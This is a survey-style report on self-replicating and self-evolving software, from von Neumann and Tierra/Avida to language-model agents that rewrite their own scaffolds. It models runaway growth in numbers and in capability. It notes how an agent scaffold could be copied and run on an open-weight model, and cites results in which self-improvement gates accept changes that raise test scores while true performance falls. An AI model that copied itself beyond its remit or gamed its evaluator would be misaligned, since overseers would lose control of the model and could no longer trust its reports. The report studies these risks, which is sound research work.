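# Self-replicating and self-evolving software: what the experiments show about runaway growth

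## Self-copying software, self-changing software and two kinds of runaway growth

Self-replicating software makes working copies of itself. The best-known kind is the computer worm, which sends its own code to another machine and starts it running there. Self-modifying software changes its own instructions, with or without copying itself. For example, a coding assistant might rewrite the tool it uses to edit files. Evolution requires copying, differences between parent and offspring, and a process that determines which variants keep copying. Nils Aall Barricelli combined all three in 1953 on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Numbers copied themselves along a row of 512 memory cells and changed when they collided. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, consider these the first known experiments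 in simulated evolution.

Copying, change and evolution don't always occur together in practice, so this report defines the terms for them separately. A self-replicator is a program that produces a working copy of itself when it runs. Self-modification is when a program changes its own code, prompts, tools or notes. The mutation operator is whatever produces the changes between parent and offspring. In the early experiments it was random errors, and since 2023 it has often been a language model prompted for an edit. Selection is the process that determines which variants persist. Sometimes variants compete for memory or processor time without being scored. When selection uses an explicit score, the evaluator is the test, benchmark or judge that produces it. A moderate rate of errors can help, but above a rate called the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve a program of a given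 length.

Many of the experiments take place in a soup, a shared pool of short programs that run on and overwrite one another. A self-replicator may appear in a soup and then vanish, so its first appearance is not necessarily a takeover, which happens when one kind of self-replicator spreads through most of the population. What happens after a takeover matters as much as the takeover itself. Evolution is called open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms, and researchers have proposed several formal measures of this property.

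### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Living things reproduce without becoming simpler each generation, but whether a machine could copy itself at all was once a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of that machine as well as the apparatus to build it, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last.

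The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s, on paper, how a machine could escape it too. His design, described in *From Idea to Reality*, has three units. A building unit reads a tape that carries an encoded description of some machine, and builds that machine. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit runs the other two in the right order. The machine can reproduce itself if its tape describes these same three units. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that the copying unit turns the tape into three copies. The building unit uses up one to make a new set of units, another goes to the offspring, and the last stays with the parent. Both machines can then repeat the process. The tape never has to contain a description of itself, because the machine uses it once as instructions and once as an object to duplicate.

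Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, which could be any machine. A random change to the description of the building, copying or control unit usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. If the change is to the description of the fourth unit instead, the offspring still reproduces and passes the change on. This is an inheritable mutation, and with it the design has everything evolution needs except selection. Von Neumann also conjectured that there is a threshold of complexity below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and above which they can build more complex ones, in a process that may become explosive. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to measure complexity, which made the conjecture hard to test.

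### Good's intelligence explosion and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good reached a similar idea by thinking about intelligence. In *The Scientist Speculates* (1962) he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Three years later he published the famous version of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

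Good's "unquestionably" is not justified merely by a machine's ability to design a better one. The outcome also depends on how much better each new machine is and how much work the next step takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as the central open question, which it calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the missing premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If this premise fails, Good's chain of designers can continue forever in steps too small to matter.

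Good gave no procedure for choosing the improvements, but Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) supplied a mathematically exact one. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formal statement of the future reward it should maximise, taking into account the computing resources used. The searcher generates proposed rewrites with candidate proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now brings higher utility than keeping the current program, which would go on searching for something better. The machine then executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, even the proof searcher. A rewrite that passes this test is therefore the best one available, relative to the axioms, so the machine does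 not get stuck after a small early gain.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must pass over some improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must skip improvements whose value it cannot prove. A real machine must also skip those it cannot prove within its time and memory. Present-day AI has a more basic problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a large neural network will react to a new tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, so even a seemingly useful tool may confuse the assistant if it was tuned for a different setup. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and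 colleagues, 2025) also places the difficulty in getting the required model and proof for a complex learning system. Chance events in the environment do not rule out a proof in principle, since a proof can be about probabilities.

Builders of real systems therefore test changes instead of proving them, which gives a weaker guarantee. In one of the simulations by Wu and colleagues, a gate accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. Over 40 rounds of proposals, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. Wu and colleagues limit such mistakes with an error budget, which allows the first confirmation test an error probability of 0.05/(1×2), the next 0.05/(2×3), and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests follow, so the chance of ever accepting a useless change stays below 5% if the sampling is fair.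 This method requires more testing and misses some improvements.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in the general case, no gate that always finishes its check can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approved it and well if the check rejected it, so the check is wrong either way. Guarantees are possible if designers cap the length of the tests and the number of proposals, but they cover only the score on those tests. Moser and colleagues also constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers true performance.

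### Language-model agents and their scaffolds

Most systems that now rewrite themselves are language-model agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, reading the state of a task, choosing an action such as running code or sending a message, and receiving the result, until it reaches a stopping condition. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and controlling code around the model that make this possible.

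A scaffold consists largely of ordinary files, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own scaffold. Changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, is harder because useful changes require expensive further training. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, used a frozen model, whose weights stay the same while the scaffold changes. Their system also keeps an archive of earlier variants from which new ones may branch.

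Copying a scaffold takes seconds, but the copy also needs a model to work. It can use one through an account with a company that runs models, or it can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on a large enough machine.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery by which it improves. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

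### Runaway growth in numbers

"Runaway" growth can mean that software keeps multiplying or that it keeps improving, and either can happen without the other. For example, a worm can fill a network with identical copies, and a single agent can improve for months without copying itself.

Runaway growth in numbers means that copies multiply exponentially until a resource runs out or someone stops them. Whether it begins depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before something removes it. If a program makes one new copy a day and each copy survives three days on average, the reproduction number is 3 and the population grows. If defenders cut survival to half a day, the number drops to 0.5 and the population dies out, even though the program copies itself as fast as before. The reproduction number doesn't measure how fast the population grows. A program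 that copies itself hourly and survives three hours also has a reproduction number of 3, but its population grows 24 times as fast.

The simplest model that includes a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of copies, and r is the growth rate per copy when resources are plentiful. r equals the copying rate minus the removal rate, which is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds a day, for the program that survives three days. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available machines, memory or energy can hold. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. The population adds copies fastest when it reaches half of K, then growth slows until it stops at K. Researchers have fitted S-shaped curves of this kind to real worm outbreaks.

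Machines, memory and energy are always finite, so every real population must level off unless it collapses first. Knowing that a self-replicator stopped spreading therefore tells us little unless we also know the size at which it stopped and how fast it got there. Take a program that starts as one copy and doubles every hour while it has room. If K, the number of copies there is room for, is 1,000, the program fills half the available space in about 10 hours. Making K a thousand times larger adds only about 10 more hours.

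### Runaway improvement

Runaway improvement means that each improvement makes the next one at least as large or as fast, so progress does not level off. Suppose the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is a times the one before. With a = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The system improves in every round, but its total gain approaches 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points and never exceeds it. With a = 1, it gains 10 points every round and the total grows without limit. With a above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

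| Fraction a | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 95.8 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 300.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 1,644.9 | none |

After three rounds, the totals for 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 lie within six points of one another, so it would be hard to tell from a short experiment with noisy scores whether a process will stall or run away. A benchmark capped at 100% also forces any curve to flatten near the top, whatever the system can do. There is also no reason to expect this number to stay constant in a real process.

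Yudkowsky introduces the same threshold with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. In the Chicago pile of 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Crossing the threshold does not by itself determine how fast the count grows. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

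*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies this idea to AI research. Its "recursive reproduction number" is the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when this ratio is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the basic model, more computers or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress does not prove a runaway. A runaway can also end as easy discoveries run out and the ratio falls back below 1.

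For continuous progress the usual model is

dC/dt = kC^p

where C is capability, k a constant (unrelated to the reactor's) and p the strength of the feedback. With p = 1 growth is exponential. With p below 1 it is slower than exponential: at p = 0.5, for instance, capability eventually rises with the square of time. With p above 1 something stranger happens, and Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, build their tests for a "singularity" around it: capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Starting from C = 1 with k = 0.1 a year and p = 2, capability doubles in 5 years, reaches 10 after 9 years and 100 after 9.9, and the equation breaks down at year 10. With p = 1 and the same k, it has reached only about 2.7 by then.

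When p is below 1, capability still rises without limit, though its percentage growth keeps falling, whereas progress stops when a is below 1. This equation produces a plateau only if k shrinks. The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure capability, since taking the logarithm turns an exponential curve into a straight line. No physical system reaches infinite capability. Jafari and colleagues turn limits on power, memory and bandwidth into ceilings on the rate of improvement, which limit growth here as K does for a population.

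### Four questions for every case

We can compare experiments as different as a soup of random code and an agent that edits its own prompts by asking what each process copies, what varies from one version to the next, what selects among the versions, and what stops the process.

The answers differ even among Barricelli's own experiments. His process copied numbers, and collisions changed them. At first nothing evaluated the numbers, and whatever copied itself successfully within the 512 cells persisted. Later, when two number organisms contested the same place, he evaluated them with a simple game, TacTix, and only the winner reproduced. The organisms' play improved over the generations. Memory limited the size of the population. The rules limited how much novelty appeared, and under a single uniform rule, organisms emerged but their evolution did not stay open-ended. When Barricelli applied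 different rules in different stretches of the row, the changes went on for longer.

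## Tierra and Avida: hand-written copying programs left to evolve

In Barricelli's experiments, numbers spread along a row because the simulated world's update rule copied them. In Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, a program leaves offspring only if its own instructions build a second program when they run. Avida, which dates from 1993, keeps this principle but has different rules for memory and processor time.

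Ray, a tropical ecologist, set out in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) to study the origin of diversity rather than the origin of life. He wrote the first copying program by hand, then watched to see whether its descendants would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray had three reasons for not using real machine code. Evolving programs might turn into worms that are hard to remove because their code keeps changing, whereas inside a simulated computer they are only data. Programs tied to one kind of hardware would also become obsolete when it did. Finally, ordinary machine code is so brittle that almost any random change breaks the program, so it might not evolve much at all. Ray noted that this third reason might make the other two irrelevant.

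He therefore designed a language of 32 instructions that tolerates random changes better. In most machine codes, a jump specifies an exact address. A Tierra program instead marks places in its code with short patterns built from two do-nothing instructions, written 0 and 1. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest place marked with the opposite pattern, 1110.

The programs share a memory, called the soup, that holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has exclusive write access to its own block of memory and to a second block where it builds its offspring, but any program may read or run another's code.

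Ray's ancestor program is 80 instructions long, and 48 are do-nothing markers. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and executes a "divide" instruction that gives the offspring its own simulated processor. Then it starts on the next offspring. It executes 839 instructions to make the first copy and 813 to make each later one.

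A circular queue called the slicer shares out processor time by letting each program in turn execute a small number of instructions. A second queue, the reaper, removes programs once they fill about 80% of the soup. New programs join at the bottom, and the reaper kills whichever is at the top. A program usually moves up one place when one of its instructions fails, and it can move down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die early, but every program's risk of death rises with age.

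Mutations come from three sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. It flips bits more often during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Finally, instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

The soup started with a single ancestor and filled up after about 400,000 executed instructions, when it held about 375 programs and their unfinished offspring. Ray's laptop executed about 12 million instructions an hour, so this took roughly two minutes. After that, programs typically reproduced only once before the reaper removed them, so the reproduction number had fallen to about 1. From then on, the main change was in the kinds of programs in the soup.

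### Parasites and resistant hosts

The first parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Ray traced one of them to a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. When a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures its length only up to the start of the copying routine. It gets 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces an offspring without that routine.

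The 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone in a soup. When complete programs are nearby, it searches for a copying routine and finds one in a neighbour's code, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. The parasite's processor then runs that routine while still holding the parasite's address and length, so the routine copies the parasite. The host loses nothing directly, but it now competes with a program that has little more than half as much code to copy.

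The parasites limit their own numbers because they need hosts within reach. When Ray turned mutation off and put the two kinds together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. As hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, and these failures moved the parasites up the reaper's queue. The hosts recovered as the parasites died.

In freely evolving soups, programs of 79 instructions often took over and kept the parasites out for long periods. When Ray placed one parasite between two of these programs, it reproduced a little and then died out. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. It had descended from the 45-instruction parasite in one step, when seven instructions replaced one. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length and none could invade, so the success depended on the exact code.

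Some hosts not only resisted parasites but also used them to reproduce. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the routine never returned control. It replaced the address and length in the parasite's processor with the host's own, and from then on that processor made copies of the host. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants then shrank to 61 instructions by relying on one another. Each could reproduce only next to a similar program, whose code passed control back to it. Later, programs of 27 instructions occupied the space between these cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed.

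Nobody wrote any of these strategies or rewarded them with a score. They arose because the programs had become part of one another's environment. Ashford and colleagues report that Barricelli saw a simpler case in the 1950s, when some of his number organisms could copy themselves only in the presence of a host, and the host sometimes died. Still, Ray's design made parasitism possible. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting one another's code but lets them run it, and all the parasites above depend on running code that belongs to others.

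Parasites can also preserve variety. Ray started a soup with host programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. He did each run only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Shrinking programs and the end of change

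Whether programs shrink or grow in Tierra depends largely on how the slicer is set to divide processor time. *Complex Structures* explains that if every program gets an equal share, selection strongly favours shrinking, because a shorter program finishes its copy sooner and leaves more offspring. Ray could also make the share proportional to a program's length, which removes this advantage, or give long programs more than a proportional share.

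Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1992) that programs became up to 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours when selection favoured small size. That would cut the ancestor's 839 instructions per copy to about 146. One descendant, 22 instructions long, used six processor cycles to copy each instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

Another descendant reached the same speed in a more elaborate way. Ray found it at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, which he describes in *an intricate adaptation*. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, lowers a counter, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. The descendant's loop copies three instructions per pass, so it spends less time jumping. Human programmers call this technique unrolling the loop. *INCREASING COMPLEXITY* treats this as evidence that evolution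 can make a program more complex, since the new program fits a more complicated method into 36 instructions. The new program still only copies itself, as the ancestor did, but more efficiently. Any program needs some minimum processor time to copy itself, so gains of this kind must eventually stop.

The longest runs Ray described in 1991, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, gave no advantage to small or large programs. Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. Long quiet periods and short chaotic ones followed. Two of these communities died out.

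When selection favoured large programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions. In one run they passed 23,000 with no apparent limit. A program that long and the copy it was building would take up about three quarters of the memory in a soup of the usual size.

Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* in August 2000 that, after a long rich period, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He acknowledged that the community of programs might become more complex before then. The individual programs generally did not become more complex, apart from a few cases like the unrolled loop.

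### Tierra on a network

Ray tried to escape this stasis with a version of Tierra that ran on many computers at once. He reasoned that one complex program could fill all the space in a small soup. A network offered more room and more varied conditions. Tierra ran in the background and stopped whenever someone used the machine, so its processor time rose and fell differently on each computer. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) hoped to get thousands of people to run it.

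Programs could now move between real machines, but they still ran only on the simulated computer. Ray (1995) also planned hard limits on how much each program could communicate, to keep mutants from flooding the network. The computer company Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

The new ancestor imitated a simple multicellular animal. Its "cells" were threads, separate streams of execution within one program, and two threads counted as the same cell type if they ran the same instructions. In the later version, two cells copied the code while eight compared conditions on different machines and recommended where to send the offspring. Ray wanted to know whether this division of labour would survive and whether new cell types would evolve.

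In early tests in June 1996, the network lost more than 90% of the programs that tried to move. At that rate, a program that sends all its offspring to other machines must produce more than ten, on average, for one to survive, so its reproduction number is much lower than that of a program that keeps them on its own machine. The programs soon evolved to reproduce only on their own machine.

Later, while the sensing system was still faulty, the division of labour disappeared, usually within a day, since a simpler design was better for programs that could not sense anything useful. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, described one descendant that had lost the sensing genes and used all its cells for copying. It had 256 cells, the most the software allowed, and moved between machines at random. Only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome were in use.

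Once the sensing system worked, programs instead kept their sensing cells indefinitely, and genes sometimes duplicated, as Ray (1998) reported in *Functional Sensory System*. One copy then ran in the sensing cells and the other in the copying cells, and the two gradually diverged. Biologists consider such duplication and divergence an important route to complex genomes. *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a contemporary newspaper article, reported three such duplications and described the increases in complexity as modest.

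In his February 1998 *Discussion* of the results, Ray counted the survival of the two cell types as a success but reported no new types. By August 2000 he could report a third, because the sensing work had split between two kinds of cell. This was progress beyond the original Tierra, but only one step. Ray called it a first indication, and wrote that the programs evolved in any such system so far had contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information.

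### How Avida differs

Each program in Avida occupies one cell of a grid and has its own private memory. It cannot run or overwrite a neighbour's code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. Luis Zaman later added parasites to Avida. A parasite infects hosts that perform the same task it does and usually takes 80% of a host's processor time.

When an Avida program divides, its offspring goes into one of the eight neighbouring cells or into the parent's own cell, chosen at random. Any program already in that cell dies. Avida has no reaper's queue, so a program can't postpone its death by avoiding errors.

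Avida programs can also earn extra processor time by solving logic tasks. A program reads in strings of 32 ones and zeros, combines them and outputs the result. If all 32 digits are correct for a rewarded task, the program runs faster for the rest of its life. A program's copying speed therefore depends on how efficiently it copies itself and how many tasks it can perform. The tasks act as an evaluator in the sense of the first section, but the programs still do their own copying.

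### Evolving a hard function from easier ones

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test whether random mutation and selection can produce a feature that works only when many parts are in place. Their target was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program must execute NAND at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest solution the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions, not counting any code for copying.

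Each population began with 3,600 identical ancestors that could copy themselves but could not perform logic operations. Each ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 were blank filler. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another. Each new genome also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The runs lasted long enough for 15,873 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

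In the main experiment, nine functions earned rewards, and harder ones earned more. The two easiest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible choices. In a third experiment, they rewarded only EQU.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU | Share |
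|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 | 34% |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the failure of all 50 populations rewarded only for EQU could not. Those populations tried more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million), so less searching does not explain the failure either. EQU might still evolve without the simpler rewards, since 50 populations that each had a 6% chance of success would all fail about one time in 22.

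Lenski and colleagues could reconstruct every step because the software recorded each ancestor. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 steps that changed the code, of which 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever carried the code that this step produced. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost that function. A selection process that rejected every harmful change would have missed this path.

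The first EQU program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. In the 23 successful populations, the parents of the first EQU programs performed four to eight of the simpler functions. No particular simpler function was necessary, because each was missing in at least one parent.

The researchers rewarded the intermediate steps, which might seem to rig the outcome. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps and that the experiment confirms this. That settles the biological point, but for runaway improvement it matters that people designed these steps and that there were only nine. A program that performs all nine functions can still evolve to copy itself more efficiently, but it gets no reward for performing any other function.

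### The error threshold

A simple model gives the error threshold. Suppose the best program in a full world makes σ copies in the time any of its mutants takes to make one. It has L instructions and miscopies each with probability μ. It copies all L correctly with probability (1 − μ)^L, so it makes σ(1 − μ)^L perfect copies in the time a mutant takes to make one copy.

In a full world, deaths balance births. When the best program is rare, almost everything around it is a mutant, so programs die at the rate at which mutants reproduce, which is 1. The best program can increase only if it replaces itself faster than that:

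σ(1 − μ)^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can preserve:

L < ln σ / −ln(1 − μ) ≈ ln σ / μ

If σ = 2 and μ = 0.01, the limit is 0.693/0.01005, or just under 69 instructions.

The same model predicts how common the best program becomes. If x is its share of the population, the average copying rate is σx + (1 − x). The share stops changing when this average equals σ(1 − μ)^L, which gives x = (σ(1 − μ)^L − 1)/(σ − 1). With the same values of σ and μ:

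| Length L | Chance of a perfect copy | σ(1 − μ)^L | Final share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | 1.64 | 64% |
| 40 | 66.9% | 1.34 | 34% |
| 60 | 54.7% | 1.09 | 9% |
| 68 | 50.5% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 69 | 49.98% | 0.9997 | 0% |

The best program becomes rarer as its length approaches the limit. At 69 instructions it still copies itself twice as fast as its competitors, but mutation removes it faster than selection can restore it.

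Copying faster doesn't raise the length limit much, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of σ. Even a program that copies itself 1,000 times as fast as its mutants can be no longer than 687 instructions at this error rate. Copying more accurately raises the limit much more, about tenfold if μ falls to a tenth.

The model roughly fits the two Tierra communities that died. Their mutation rate stayed the same while their programs became about ten times longer, and both died soon after the dominant length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suggested that the genomes had "melted". His usual copying error rates were between 0.0004 and 0.001 per instruction. With σ = 2, these rates give limits of about 1,730 and 690 instructions, respectively, close to the lengths at which the communities died. The comparison is rough because nobody measured σ, Tierra's other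 sources of mutation would lower the limit, and harmless mutations would raise it.

### When slower copiers win

In the model, every error is harmful, but many real errors are not. A mutation in the 35 filler instructions of Lenski's ancestor did not affect its copying. The threshold depends on the number of instructions that cannot change without harming the program, which can differ greatly between programs of equal length.

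Suppose one program copies itself at speed 2 and depends on 50 vital instructions, while another copies at speed 1.5 and depends on only 20. At an error rate of 0.5% per instruction, the first produces working copies at a rate of 2 × 0.995^50, or 1.56, and the second at 1.36. At 2%, the rates are 0.73 and 1.00. The slower program produces more working copies once the error rate passes about 0.95%.

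Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues found this effect in Avida in 2001. They evolved 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at various mutation rates. The slower copier won in all 12 pairs when the rate was high enough. This was a demanding test because these pairs had the largest differences in speed.

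Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, explained the result by picturing copying speed as height in a landscape. A fast copier may occupy a high, narrow peak, where most mutations make its offspring much slower. A slower copier may occupy a low, broad peak, where mutated offspring copy themselves almost as well as the parent. The researchers called this effect "survival of the flattest".

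Wilke and Adami (2003) noted that a population's average success can rise while its individual programs become slower, if more of their offspring work. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) traced how Avida programs become more tolerant of mutations. Their vital sections become less dependent on one another, so that one mutation no longer changes how damaging the next one is. This often slows copying. Selection for rapid spread therefore does not always produce the fastest copier, especially when copying is unreliable.

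### What the designers fixed in advance

Tierra and Avida both start from an ancestor written by their designers. Ray wrote in 1998 that Tierra was explicitly not about how replication begins. Later researchers studied that question by starting without a working ancestor. The choice of ancestor can also affect what evolves. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, compared a 15-instruction ancestor from Avida's designers with 58 self-replicators of the same length that they had found among random sequences. They ran ten populations from each for 10,000 generations. All 58 evolved at least one rewarded function in at least one run. The hand-written ancestor did so in only one of its ten runs and came last overall. A poor result from one ancestor may therefore be weak evidence of what the system could do with another.

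Memory was also fixed in advance, at 60,000 instructions in most of Ray's Tierra runs and 3,600 cells in the Avida experiments by Lenski and colleagues. Avida's rewards don't allow runaway growth either, because they only determine each program's share of a fixed supply of processor time, which averages 30 instructions per program in each round. The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions has a reward factor of 2^25, about 34 million times the ancestor's. But this advantage disappears once all its neighbours perform the same functions.

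The rules for removing programs were also fixed. A Tierra program could delay its removal by making fewer errors, and an Avida program could fill neighbouring cells faster. But the simulator's code set those rules, the memory limit and Avida's list of rewards. No program in either system could write to that code, so no mutation could change it.

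## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Avida's designers wrote its first program by hand because they assumed that self-replicators were too rare to find by chance. The standard ancestor is 15 instructions long, and Avida's language has 26 instructions, so there are 26^15, or about 1.7 × 10^21, possible programs of that length. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, calculated that 1,000 processors, each testing a million programs a second, would take about 50,000 years to find the ancestor.

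But many other programs of that length also copy themselves. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random 15-instruction programs and found 58 self-replicators. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had already found self-replicators by randomly searching programs in another language, Lisp.

### How rare copiers are

Researchers can test every possible program if the programs are short enough. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all 209 billion Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could copy themselves. No shorter Avida program can copy itself. *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map* (C G and Adami, 2021) extended the search to all 5.43 trillion programs of nine instructions. For longer programs, Adami and LaBar relied on random samples.

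| Instructions | Programs tested | Copiers | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 7 | all 8.4 billion | 0 | – |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 228 million |
| 9 | all 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 150 million |
| 15 | 1 billion | 58 | 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 | 9 million |
| 100 | 300 million | 17 | 18 million |

Copiers are about 13 times as common among programs of 15 instructions as among programs of eight. A longer program needs no more instructions to copy itself, and it has more places to put the necessary ones. Adami and LaBar measure the difficulty by information content. If F is the fraction of programs that copy themselves, then

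I = −log₂₆ F

I is the number of instructions that would all have to be exactly right to make a program as rare as a self-copying one. It is 5.9 for programs of eight instructions, 5.1 for 15 and 4.9 for 30. It rises to 5.1 for 100, perhaps because a long program is more likely to contain an instruction that spoils the copying.

All these figures depend on the programming language. If one of Avida's 26 instructions meant "copy the whole program", self-copying programs would be very easy to find.

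### Copiers that multiply but barely improve

A self-replicator can evolve only if some of its altered offspring can also reproduce. A nine-instruction Avida program has 225 variants that differ from it in one instruction, because each of the nine can change into any of 25 others. For the most robust self-replicator that C G and Adami found, 74 of these variants also copy themselves. None of the most fragile one's variants do, so it could fill a soup with exact copies but couldn't evolve through single substitutions.

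LaBar and colleagues measured how well random copiers improve. They let each of 170 copiers, which were 8, 15 or 30 instructions long, evolve for 1,000 generations in a population of 3,600, with selection only for faster reproduction. All but about 3% became more than twice as fast. The researchers called the rest "evolutionary sterile", but the label covers copiers that improved only a little, so it does not mean that they could never evolve.

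None of the copiers that were 15 or 30 instructions long copied itself exactly, even with mutation switched off. Most produced shorter offspring, which could then reproduce. LaBar and colleagues call such programs proto-replicators. Proto-replicators make evolution easier to start, because a random program can begin a lineage without copying itself accurately.

The first copier can also limit what evolves later. The 914 eight-instruction copiers belong to two types with different copying mechanisms, and no chain of single substitutions through working copiers leads from one type to the other. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each copier in a world that rewarded Avida's nine logic functions. Only one type evolved any of the functions. Its programs also grew longer, which gave them room for new code. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and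 Adami, 2015) had found a trade-off in evolvability between two such types when program length was fixed. C G and colleagues found no trade-off once programs could grow.

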